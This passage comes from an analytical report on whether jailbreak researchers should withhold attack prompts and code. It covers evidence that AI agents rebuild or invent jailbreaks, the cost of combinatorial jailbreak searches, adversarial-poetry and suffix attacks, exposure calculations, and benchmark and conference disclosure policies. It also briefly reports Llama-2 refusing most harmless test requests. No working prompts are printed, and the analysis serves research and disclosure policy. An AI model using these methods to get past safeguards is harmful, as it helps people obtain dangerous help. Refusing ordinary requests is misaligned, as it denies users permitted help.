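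That possibility also affects what jailbreakers are willing to reveal. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting attacks openly, withheld a universal jailbreak, citing fear of more model bans. Most authors who withhold a prompt are worried about what attackers would do with it, whereas Pliny was worried about the government's reaction. Redacting the prompt doesn't remove that worry, because news that a universal jailbreak exists might be enough to cause a ban. A researcher with the same fear might not tell the developer either, leaving the developer to find the weakness without help.

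## How fast withheld attacks are rediscovered or rebuilt

Withholding a prompt or program keeps it from attackers only until someone finds the same attack independently or works it out from the paper. This gives developers time to repair their models if rediscovery or rebuilding takes months, or if few people can do it at all, but if it usually takes an afternoon, withholding inconveniences other researchers for very little benefit. There is now some evidence on this, but most of it doesn't measure exactly what an author needs to know.

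### Two positions

People who think withholding is pointless argue that most jailbreaks contain little that is new. The techniques are public, so people who search tend to reach similar results, as Barton-Cooper did when his template turned out to resemble an earlier prompt by Pliny. Knowing that an attack works also helps a searcher, because it shows that the search can succeed and roughly where to look. Zou and colleagues argued in 2023 that any dedicated team would discover their method. AI agents can now do much of the reading, coding and testing, so an attacker may no longer need a team. The attackers who could do the most damage, such as a well-funded criminal group, are also the best able to rebuild an attack, so on this view redaction mainly stops people who pose little danger.

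Supporters of withholding reply that most people who could rebuild an attack never will. Someone who briefly considers defrauding a neighbour may paste a published prompt into a chatbot but won't spend a weekend on trial and error. Each failed attempt also passes through the developer's monitors and may get the attacker's account banned. If rebuilding the attack takes three weeks, the developer may have repaired the model by then. Authors can hold this view without expecting withholding to stop experts, as Bisconti and colleagues did when they withheld their story prompts.

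Both sides can therefore agree that a skilled team will get the attack, but they disagree about how many other people would get it, how soon, and whether the model would still be vulnerable by then.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of reconstruction, using a system of AI agents that read a jailbreak paper and write a working program for the attack. One agent plans the program, a second writes it, and a third checks it line by line against the plan. The last two repeat their work until the program passes the check or the system reaches a limit. The team built the system to keep safety benchmarks up to date, because engineers can take weeks or months to add a new attack by hand.

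The agents rebuilt 30 attacks published between October 2023 and December 2025, taking an average of 28.2 minutes per attack (range 3 to 96). The team then ran each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

This average makes the copies look more exact than they were, because an attack that did 20 points better than in its paper offsets one that did 16 points worse. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.7 points. That is still close, given that many papers leave out settings that affect the result and commercial models don't always give the same answer twice.

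The 28.2 minutes covers writing and checking the code, but not fully measuring the success rate or building the shared library that supplied most of the code in a typical attack program. Fang and colleagues have published their system, so later users can skip building the library. They acknowledge that this could make attacks easier to misuse.

If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published success rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. This reduced the average shortfall of the six attacks that needed it from 16.2 points to 7.6. An attacker could do the same, since papers normally report the success rate that a good copy should reach.

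It is harder to know how far the result applies to other papers. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. Their system can't yet handle attacks that need a model's parameters, such as suffix search, or attacks that use images. They also don't say how many attacks the agents tried and failed to rebuild, so the 30 successes show that agents can rebuild many attacks quickly, but not what share they can rebuild.

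### What the code added

For 22 of the attacks, the agents could consult the original authors' published code, so these results offer little evidence about the effect of withholding code. The other eight attacks, from seven papers, had no usable public code, and the agents worked from the papers' text alone. In a separate test, the agents rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the original code and once without it.

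| Attacks | Number | Published ASR | Rebuilt from text alone | Rebuilt with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With public code | 22 | 81.8% | not tested as a group | 83.8% |
| Without usable code | 8 | 90.0% | 85.6% | not possible |
| Rebuilt both ways | 5 | 77.0% | 66.5% | 86.3% |

The first two rows are averages of the results that Fang and colleagues list for each attack. The eight attacks rebuilt from text scored an average of 4.5 points below the results in their original papers, and the average absolute difference was 5.2 points. The largest shortfall was 11.8 points. For three of the eight, the original paper used human judges and the new test used GPT-4o, so part of the difference may come from the change of judge. The researchers who devised the attacks may have had ordinary reasons for not releasing code, such as lack of time, so they may not have been trying to keep the attacks secret.

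The five attacks that agents rebuilt both with and without the code give a cleaner comparison, because only the agents' access to the code changed. The code added about 5 points for two attacks, one of which was little more than a template, and 48.6 points for an elaborate attack that runs over several conversation turns. The team found that the code mostly supplied small settings missing from the papers, so withholding it probably makes the biggest difference to how hard complicated attacks are to rebuild.

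The team chose the five partly because some had shown large gains in the main test, so the average probably overstates what code usually adds. An attacker can do harm without matching the published success rate, and even without code, the rebuilt attacks succeeded on about two thirds of requests. One had a higher success rate than its paper reported.

### Copying the prompts

The agents had a large advantage over someone trying to rebuild a carefully redacted attack, because they were instructed to copy every template that a paper printed, word for word, and to look for more in the appendices. The experiment therefore measures the effect of withholding code while printing the prompts, which is small if the attack is simple.

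Fang and colleagues' experiment does not measure what authors achieve by withholding prompts. An agent that read the poetry paper would have to write its own poems. It would probably have more trouble with Barton-Cooper's template, because he withheld how its parts fit together. Fang and colleagues could measure the effect of withholding by blanking out the templates in the same 30 papers and running the agents again. The difference in results would show how much protection each author could have gained.

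The rebuilt attacks were also less effective against newer models. Most comparisons with the original papers used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When the team ran all 30 attacks on ten models, the average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But one attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, and another on 82% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B. Someone who rebuilds 30 attacks can use whichever works best, so quickly rebuilding the attacks from many papers is more dangerous than rebuilding the attack from any one of them.

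AI companies might try to stop their models from rebuilding withheld attacks. The team used commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and also tested replacing the one that did the planning with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. With Kimi, the success rate of the most complex attack fell from 100% to 46%, while that of a simple attack the agents had rebuilt from text alone went from 79% to 82%. Refusals by commercial models might therefore slow the rebuilding of complex attacks but would do little to slow that of simple ones. Both commercial and open-weight models have improved since the team chose these.

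### The price of a different jailbreak

An attacker doesn't need the jailbreak that a paper withholds if another one works on the same model. The best estimates of what it costs to find one are still those Timm and colleagues made for FAR.AI in July 2026. They estimated about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

They started from 67 mostly public techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tried the rest on a second set of 24 requests. If a combination did well again, they tried it on all 72 requests in the field.

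About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's choices worked far more often. The random search and the expert did best against the same models and fields, so the expert's experience mostly reduced the number of attempts needed and did not reveal new kinds of weakness.

These results suggest that withholding one more working combination would have done little to protect Grok 4.5 from anyone able to run such a search, since they could expect to find another after about 16 tries. But none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so publishing one for either model would have given attackers something this kind of search had failed to find.

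The $58 is the amount the team spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it works, Timm and colleagues estimated a cost of $102 to $206 per field for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology. The search behind these estimates found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. They calculated that finding one, if it exists, would probably cost more than $14,200.

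Even the higher figures are small, but they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for assembling and scoring jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures show which models are harder to jailbreak but not how much a jailbreak would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search. That person would still have to assemble them and test the result.

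FAR.AI withheld details of the successful combinations and offers the full report to governments, developers and established researchers who apply. This suggests that the combinations give attackers something beyond what their public parts provide.

### Do published prompts stop working?

Timm and colleagues adapted the prompts they found because they expected developers to have patched exact copies. If developers generally do this, the exact wording of a published prompt soon stops working, but an attacker who rebuilds a withheld prompt in different words may have a version that keeps working.

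However, Timm and colleagues did not report how exact copies compared with adapted versions, and FAR.AI had published a counterexample two months earlier. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), it reported that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In its tests, attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. A published prompt therefore loses its value only if the developer responds to it, which an author can check by trying old public prompts on the developer's newest model.

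### The best-defended models

Withholding is most likely to work where jailbreaks are rare. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), people spent a combined 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's filters and found only one universal jailbreak. Few attackers could repeat that effort, so publishing the prompt would have given many more people a universal jailbreak.

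Specialists with good tools are much faster. Davies leads a team of them at the British government's AI Security Institute. The summary of his talk reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but that the testers broke every system they tried. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a fortyfold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

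Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but it would not stop a determined expert. It may stop nearly everyone else, because these testers are professionals with purpose-built software. In one test that The Star describes, they used a custom program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. Nobody knows how many malicious people could do the same without the developer noticing.

The number of people who could rebuild a withheld attack is probably growing. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* acknowledges that finding the weaknesses jailbreaks exploit has typically taken specialised expertise and human ingenuity, but it introduces an automated attack. Anyone who gets a program like that working needs less expertise and ingenuity.

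More recent results show that the models still differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's because FAR.AI counted reusable jailbreaks.

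An attacker with a small chance of success per attempt can also keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 69% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 25% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. The true figures are probably lower because real attempts often fail for the same reason. A developer may also suspend the account before any attempt succeeds. An attacker with a published universal jailbreak would avoid both problems.

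### Agents that look for new attacks

AI agents can invent attacks as well as rebuild them. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues gave coding agents a library of existing attack programs with their results, and a script for testing new programs. Each new program went into the library so that later attempts could build on it. Without human help, the agents produced attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

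One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks content against safety rules. The new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of requests that the agents had not used in the search, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Existing methods succeeded on at most 50%.

This is good evidence that withheld attacks can be rediscovered. New ideas were rare, so most of the improvement presumably came from combining and adjusting known methods. If an author withholds a modest variation on a public algorithm, an agent will probably find something as good. An original attack may stay hidden longer, though the paper's description would help others rebuild it.

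The agents depended on code that earlier authors had released, and would have had far less to build on if those authors had all withheld it. Withholding one more program today makes little difference, because more than 30 are already public. The attacks also needed access to the target's parameters, so they are a direct threat mainly to open-weight models.

### Has anyone rebuilt a withheld jailbreak?

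*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) may have rebuilt the automatic version of the adversarial poems, the best-known withheld prompts. It used DeepSeek-R1 to turn harmful requests into poems and tested them on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. The success rate rose from 10.4% in prose to 46.9% in verse. Bisconti and colleagues had reported a rise from 8% to 43% for the original, averaged over 25 models.

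The match is striking, but it is unclear whether the test was an independent replication. It appeared in May 2026, four months after Icaro Lab had set out a research programme on how such attacks work inside a model. The test also covered only one model, which was weakly defended. It does not show that anyone has matched the handwritten poems, which did much better against Claude than the automatic ones.

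João Queiroz's *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, an earlier response to the poetry paper, proposed that researchers test verse in Portuguese. It contained no replication and noted that nobody had yet independently replicated the original result. Queiroz also thought unconventional prose might work better than verse, which shows how quickly a reader who has never seen the prompts can think of other attacks based on a published idea.

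Published replications are a poor guide to how often attackers succeed in rebuilding a withheld jailbreak, because criminals have no reason to announce that they have done it and researchers who try and fail seldom write a paper about it. An experiment would give authors better evidence. Researchers could give redacted papers to ordinary users, programmers and security experts, with and without AI agents, and record how many rebuilt the attack and how long they took. The organisers would need to choose participants carefully and keep the results private.

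### An invented example

A simple calculation shows which of these unknowns matters most. The numbers below are invented. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model. Twenty of them could rebuild a withheld jailbreak from the paper in three days, and the other 80 never could. The developer fixes the model 30 days after the paper appears. Exposure is the number of attackers who have a working jailbreak multiplied by the number of days they can use it:

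exposure if published = all attackers × days until the fix

exposure if withheld = attackers who can rebuild it × (days until the fix − days needed to rebuild it)

Publishing the prompt gives 3,000 attacker-days (100 × 30), and withholding it gives 540 (20 × 27). The other rows change one or both of the main assumptions.

| Assumptions | Published | Withheld | Lower exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 can rebuild it; fix on day 30 | 3,000 | 540 | Withholding |
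| 90 can rebuild it; fix on day 30 | 3,000 | 2,430 | Withholding, by much less |
| 20 can rebuild it; publication brings the fix forward to day 5 | 500 | 540 | Publishing, narrowly |
| 90 can rebuild it; publication brings the fix forward to day 5 | 500 | 2,430 | Publishing |

In the first two rows, how much withholding achieves depends much more on how many people can rebuild the attack than on how long they take. If the 20 capable attackers used agents as fast as those in *Jailbreak Foundry* and finished in half an hour, exposure would rise only from 540 to about 600. The 28.2-minute average therefore matters less than how many attackers have such agents and would use them.

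In the last two rows, publishing gives less exposure than withholding only if it brings the fix forward far enough. The fix must come before day 5.4 if there are 20 capable attackers, or before day 24.3 if there are 90. The case for publishing is therefore strongest when an attack is easy to rebuild and the developer won't hurry without public pressure.

Five days may be enough to block one string, but a broader fix usually takes longer. Anthropic took about three weeks to build a new filter for Claude Fable 5, even though the US government had restricted the model.

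That pressure followed a private report, and nobody had published the prompt. If public results or a call from a regulator could bring the fix forward to day 5 while the prompt stayed secret, the exposure would be only 20 × 2, or 40 attacker-days. Before publishing a prompt to force a fix, an author should therefore consider whether publishing the results alone would be enough.

Waiting to publish anything until the developer has fixed the model would reduce exposure further, because the paper would then cause no exposure to that attack, though someone might discover it independently in the meantime. This works only if the developer acts. If a company never replies, exposure after publication grows by 100 attacker-days each day if the prompt is published and by 20 if it is withheld.

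The calculation also treats all attackers as equally dangerous. For fraud, the number of attackers may be a fair measure of harm, because many unskilled people can each find a victim. For biological weapons, a few skilled people could account for most of the danger, and they are likely to be among the 20 who don't need the prompt. Withholding would still cut the total from 3,000 to 540, but the harm might fall by much less.

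Finally, it assumes that nobody had another jailbreak for the same model, which in July 2026 was reasonable for Claude Fable 5 but not for Grok 4.5. An author should count only the attackers who would gain something from the paper.

### When there is no fix

Publishing an attack on an open-weight model can't speed up a fix for the copies people have already downloaded, so the main argument for publishing in the example no longer applies. After a year, publishing the prompt would give 36,500 attacker-days (100 × 365), and withholding it would give 7,240 (20 × 362).

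The gap would probably be smaller, because the number of people who can rebuild an attack is unlikely to stay at 20 for a year. If better agents raised it to 90 after six months, the exposure under withholding would more than double. Withholding gives developers time, but the developer of an open-weight model can do less with it. It can make the next version safer, although DeepSeek apparently did not do this for the public jailbreak that FAR.AI tested.

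Many attackers may not need a jailbreak, because they can use a copy of the model retrained to stop refusing. If 80 out of 100 attackers could do this, publishing the prompt would help at most the other 20. Those 20 are likely to be the least skilled, and they could use the prompt for as long as old copies of the model remained in use.

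## Checking results when the material is withheld

A researcher who wants to check a paper's results needs the jailbreak that produced them, whereas an attacker can use any jailbreak that works. Withholding can therefore hinder honest readers more than it hinders some attackers. How much it hinders those readers depends on what the authors withhold and whether anyone can still use the model they tested.

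### What readers can't check

Readers can seldom tell from a paper's text alone whether an attack works, whether the judge scored the answers correctly, or whether a particular defence would stop the attack.

A reader can try to rebuild the attack, but a failed copy does little to show that the original result was wrong. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that when they assembled known attacks for the benchmark, they could not always match the success rates in the original papers, although they tried a range of documented settings. They suggest several causes, including different definitions of success, newer models that resist old attacks, and attacks that transfer poorly.

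If a second team gets a lower success rate than the paper reported, the original prompts and completions would help it tell these causes apart. The team could first score the original completions with its own judge. A lower rate would mean the two judges disagreed. If the rate stayed the same, the team could send the original prompts to the model again, and a drop would suggest the model had changed. If the original prompts still worked but newly generated ones didn't, the problem would probably be in the team's copy of the code.

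Testing a defence is also much easier with the original prompts. Chao and colleagues reused the prompts they had collected to test five defences without running the attacks again. One filter, which blocks improbable text, reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, but it had no effect on a popular handwritten template, which still succeeded on 90% of requests. A developer who knew only that both attacks worked on Vicuna could not have predicted this difference with any confidence.

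Chao and colleagues point out that testing a defence with old prompts shows only the least an attacker could achieve, because someone who knows about the defence can adapt to it. Liao and Sun's disguised suffixes, for example, got past a filter of the same kind. A serious test therefore also needs the attack code, or someone who can write new attacks.

A test of a jailbreak defence needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refused everything would stop every jailbreak. Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even without an added defence, while Vicuna refused 9%. Authors can publish the harmless requests and the refusal rates without helping attackers, whether or not they release the jailbreaks.

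### When the model changes

Other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on a model that runs on a company's servers, even if they have every artifact. Chao and colleagues found suffixes on Vicuna that succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. After the team released them, the same suffixes' success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

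Hosted models can also become unavailable. Maple and colleagues selected ten models but lost access to two when Together AI, which hosted them, changed its service shortly afterwards. Both were open-weight, so people with enough hardware could still run them. When a developer retires a closed model, nobody outside that developer can run it.

Chao and colleagues took several steps to make their results repeatable. They set each model to always choose the most probable next token, so that the same prompt should produce the same answer. They chose an open-weight model as their judge instead of GPT-4 because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. The two models agreed with human experts about equally often. Their leaderboard records when each test took place. Even so, running certain open-weight models through a hosting service instead of locally changed success rates by up to three percentage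 points.

Once a hosted model is no longer available, the saved completions are the only direct evidence of what it did. If the authors withhold them from everyone, nobody else can check the result. The prompts can no longer do harm through that model, so authors could release them, provided they had first tested them on the model's successors and on other companies' products.

### The open approach

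JailbreakBench requires researchers to submit the prompts their attack produced before it can appear on the leaderboard. Each entry also includes the model's answers, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of attempts. Chao and colleagues may read the entries and flag any with many false successes. They forbid entrants to use the benchmark's judge in their attacks, because that could produce attacks that fool the judge instead of the model.

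The JailbreakBench researchers sent their artifacts and results to leading AI companies before publishing them. Within two months of the first version, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, had used the prompts, the judge's instructions or the collection of requests in their own work. This is good evidence that open artifacts save other people work, though it doesn't show whether attackers also used them.

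HarmBench, another benchmark from early 2024, compares automated attacks and defences on a broader range of subjects, including copyright infringement. Its developers released their jailbreak strings soon after their paper. Chao and colleagues at first wrote that HarmBench had no such artifacts, then corrected the mistake. Readers would avoid this confusion if researchers stated in their papers what they had released and where.

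Outsiders could also test HarmBench's judge, which they couldn't have done if its developers had kept it secret. Souly and colleagues found it as accurate as their own StrongREJECT judge, but Chao and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 26.8% of unsuccessful jailbreaks as successful. Many of its mistakes were on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so the choice of test examples probably explains much of the disagreement. Researchers deciding whether to use this judge can now learn where it tends to fail.

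### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons took a more closed approach in version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026. It sent 264 harmful requests in 11 subject areas to eight open-weight models, first as plain requests and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap:

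resilience gap = % of safe answers to plain requests − % of safe answers to jailbreaks

Version 0.5 left out the names of the systems it graded, but version 1.0 includes them. The table shows how Maple and colleagues divided the rest of the material.

| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and how they work | Names of the attacks used, code, settings and finished prompts |
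| Harmful requests | The collection they came from | Which attack went with which request |
| Judge | Steps, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and thresholds |
| Answers | Combined statistics | Full text, human labels and scores |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap; averages across models for each subject and attack category | Each model's results by subject or attack category |

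This is far more than a headline figure, because a reader can see what counted as unsafe and argue with the definition. Under the rules, for example, an answer is unsafe if it gives usable help, even when it also condemns the act. But several of the benchmark's findings raise questions that only someone with the withheld material could answer.

Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the altered requests, or given harmful answers in a disguised form that the judge missed. Maple and colleagues mention all three possibilities and write that they can't distinguish between them from their results. Someone who read a sample of the answers could probably make progress on this question in a day, and the conclusion would matter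 to anyone choosing a model.

The judge's published error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark's answers if all of them were safe, and more if some were unsafe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, and 35.7% for the most successful category of attack.

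The answers with human labels may have been unusually hard to judge, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. Whatever the reason, readers can't use the published rates to correct the headline figures. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute percentages as precise and put more trust in comparisons between models. But they also say the judge's errors may vary from model to model, which would affect those comparisons too.

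Nine people labelled the same 40 answers and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe, but only one person labelled the remaining 819. Independent reviewers could relabel some of those 819 answers without publishing them.

Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder for outsiders to find. MLCommons meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks, because attacks tuned to a model might work unusually well on it. After running the tests, the team found that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested. They disclosed this and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. Outsiders could not have noticed the overlap because the names of the attacks are secret.

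### Weighing the worst realistic harm

Maple and colleagues based each decision about release on the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm, reasoning that nobody can recall a published result. For each subject, they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. They also considered whether the content had lawful uses, whether attackers lacked information or materials, and how skilled the likely attackers were.

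MLCommons paid particular attention to weapons capable of mass harm because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and the need for specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles. It publishes only an average across all eight models for this subject and expects to keep doing so. It paid equal attention to child sexual exploitation because such content has no lawful purpose, but it expects to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts said they would help organisations that respond to abuse. The team considered both the severity of the harm and who could put the results to good use.

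Worst-case reasoning can justify withholding almost anything, because someone with enough imagination can connect most results to a disaster. The decision therefore depends heavily on which harms count as realistic. An attacker with only eight models to try might gain little from knowing which one gives the most help with weapons, while customers could use that information to avoid the model. FAR.AI has published results by model and field for several commercial systems, so testers disagree about whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks.

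MLCommons has a stronger reason for withholding each model's results by subject in this release, since they would be unreliable. A member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. It can't yet calculate proper margins because the judge makes too many errors and gives a yes-or-no verdict with no indication of confidence.

The sample is also small, with 24 requests in each subject. Across the eight models, the average rate of unsafe answers to plain requests about violent crime was 1.56%, or three answers out of 192. For a single model, one unsafe answer would move the rate from 0% to 4.2%, and a model that gave no unsafe answers to 24 requests could easily have a true rate of several per cent. Ranking the models on these figures would unfairly damage some companies' reputations and falsely reassure other companies' customers.

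This reason will no longer apply if MLCommons improves the judge and tests more requests. It also partly applies to the averages that MLCommons did publish. Those averages come from the same judge and have no margins of error, though they are based on eight times as many answers.

### Training on the test

MLCommons also keeps material secret for a reason unrelated to attackers. If the test prompts were public, a developer could train a model to refuse them, and the model's score would rise even if slightly different jailbreaks still worked. A developer who knew which judge the benchmark used could also train a model to produce answers that the judge happened to pass. This is why Maple and colleagues publish the scoring rules but not the judge's components.

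Chao and colleagues hoped for something similar, and argued for releasing prompts partly because developers could train on them. Both teams have a point, because training on a set of prompts may make a model safer but makes that set less useful as a test. When the suffixes stopped working on OpenAI's models, for example, users were better protected against those strings, but the new 5% success rate no longer showed how well the models would resist a new search for suffixes.

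A benchmark can reduce the conflict by using one set of prompts for practice and another for testing. MLCommons already does this in its general safety benchmark, which has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, some public and some private. The 264 requests in the jailbreak benchmark came from the public part, so only the attacks built around them were secret. MLCommons plans to use private requests in later versions. Other benchmarks change their prompts from time to time, so training a model on old prompts does less to raise its score.

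Keeping prompts secret limits which models a benchmark can test. To test a closed commercial model, MLCommons would have to send its prompts to a company's servers, where the company might keep them. MLCommons tested only open-weight models in version 1.0, partly to control what happened to the data and partly because some companies' terms may prohibit adversarial testing. The benchmark therefore has no scores for the hosted versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which far more people use than the models it tested. MLCommons has postponed such tests to later versions.

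MLCommons could publish old test prompts when it replaces them, so that outsiders could check past results. That would work better for closed models, which developers can patch, than for the eight open-weight models in this version. For the open-weight models, it could instead publish the prompts that make its mildest requests using jailbreaks that were already public.

### Who gets access

MLCommons offers its full records to "authorized auditors and trusted researchers" under controlled conditions. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is a useful check but not a fully independent one. The paper has authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of the eight models are Google's. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a review by someone with no connection to the consortium would be more convincing.

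Other authors set different conditions for access. Barton-Cooper accepts applications from AI safety institutes and affected developers, Owiredu-Ashley from verified safety researchers, and FAR.AI from governments, developers and established researchers. In each case the authors or their organisation decide who qualifies. They know best how dangerous the material is, but they also have an interest in their results holding up, and could cite security to turn away the applicant most likely to find a mistake.

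Those most likely to miss out are students, independent researchers, small companies and anyone from an institution the authors don't know. Some of them find jailbreaks themselves, such as Owiredu-Ashley, who works independently and might not count as "established" elsewhere. A small company that sells filters may need the prompts more than a large developer with its own testers. Words such as "trusted" give these applicants little idea of whether to apply or what evidence to send.

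Widening access makes it more likely that someone will leak the material or store it carelessly. Checking identities also takes time that a lone author may not have, and it is easier to pose as an unknown independent researcher than as an employee of a government institute.

Authors could make the process fairer without approving everyone. They could publish their criteria, promise a reply by a certain date, and report how many people applied and how many they refused. An outside body could hear appeals. Authors could also run tests for people they don't approve. For example, someone with a new filter could send it to the authors, who would try it on the withheld prompts and return the success rate. The applicant would have to trust the authors' figures but would not need to see the prompts.

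Maple and colleagues recommend keeping timestamped evidence in secure storage, so that a later reviewer can settle a dispute and the original researchers still get credit. Someone must remain responsible for the stored material, because if the only person who can approve applications for access changes jobs and stops reading email, later reviewers can't get it.

### What conferences require

Conferences increasingly expect authors to share the artifacts behind their results. For a jailbreak paper, this can conflict with the expectation that authors also prevent harm.

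USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, required authors to share their research materials as a condition of acceptance for its 2026 meeting. Authors who wanted to withhold something had to give detailed reasons when they submitted the paper. If the reviewers disagreed, the authors had to share the material or see the paper rejected. Acceptable reasons included licences, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns, such as those raised by exploits for undisclosed software flaws. Authors still had to publish everything that wasn't sensitive. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, failing to share could lead to rejection even after a paper had been conditionally accepted.

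The rules for 2027 are more explicit about attacks. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact. Authors must still explain the omission in an open-science appendix and, if possible, show reviewers the material in confidence. USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, but it strongly encourages one and may still reject a paper on ethical grounds. It has also stopped accepting replication studies, so researchers who check someone else's jailbreak have one fewer place to publish their results.

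ACM CCS, another leading security conference, has similar rules for 2026. Under its *Call for Papers*, authors may withhold material for responsible disclosure or because releasing "adversarial methods" too early would be dangerous. The conference encourages them to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions instead. Reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central claim without the missing material and don't find the explanation for withholding it convincing. Papers that raise ethical concerns must also include a section on ethics.

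A third conference, ACM AsiaCCS, is less specific. Its 2027 *Call for Papers* lets authors omit artifacts for "valid reasons" if they state them. Happe and Cito list a titled ethics section as compulsory for IEEE S&P in 2026, and vulnerability disclosure and harm reduction as conditional or encouraged. Machine-learning conferences can be more relaxed about code. NeurIPS published Anil and colleagues' paper on many-shot jailbreaking even though they told the conference that their code and data were proprietary.

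Security conferences that set out their exemptions do not force authors to publish a dangerous prompt. But the reviewers decide whether the danger is real, and they may know little about jailbreaks. An author who expects a sceptical reviewer may find it safer to release the prompt than to defend withholding it. Conferences could reduce this pressure by publishing examples of explanations they have accepted for withholding material.

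USENIX also offers a way to check results without publishing the material. After accepting a paper, it lets authors submit their artifacts to a separate committee, where at least two members examine them in confidence. The committee can certify that it reproduced the results even if the artifacts will never be public. This suits jailbreak research because the committee can test a hosted model before the developer changes or retires it. But the check is optional and happens only once, and a certificate doesn't help a later researcher who wants to test a new defence.

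USENIX recommends repositories that store sensitive files permanently but let the authors control who can open them. The files then remain available if a university deletes a web page, but author control has all the drawbacks of other gated access.

### Templates released before disclosure ended

Authors can follow a conference's sharing rules and still release more than they need to, as Wang, Li and colleagues did in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (June 2026). Their program builds new templates from known attacks. The templates succeeded on an average of 87% of requests to eight commercial models, from 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 99% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

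Wang and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic about the weaknesses on 21 January 2026. The paper describes this disclosure as still under way, but it links to a repository containing the code and a library of finished templates. To prevent misuse, the team replaced the harmful requests in the templates with placeholders. They encrypted the models' answers and arranged for reviewers to receive the password.

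The placeholders offer very little protection, because an attacker would have replaced the original requests anyway, and the published text is the part attackers could use most easily. Encrypting the answers keeps harmful text out of public view, but ordinary readers then can't verify the success rates, because they can't check whether the judge scored those answers correctly.

Wang and colleagues cite the ACM CCS policy on open science, but the policy did not require them to publish the templates. Since disclosure was unfinished, they could have asked for an exemption and encrypted the templates along with the answers. Reviewers would have seen everything, and the companies would have had more time. The team argues that defenders need the templates to understand how the combined attacks get past filters. The templates do help defenders, but the team could have sent them to defenders first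 and released them later.

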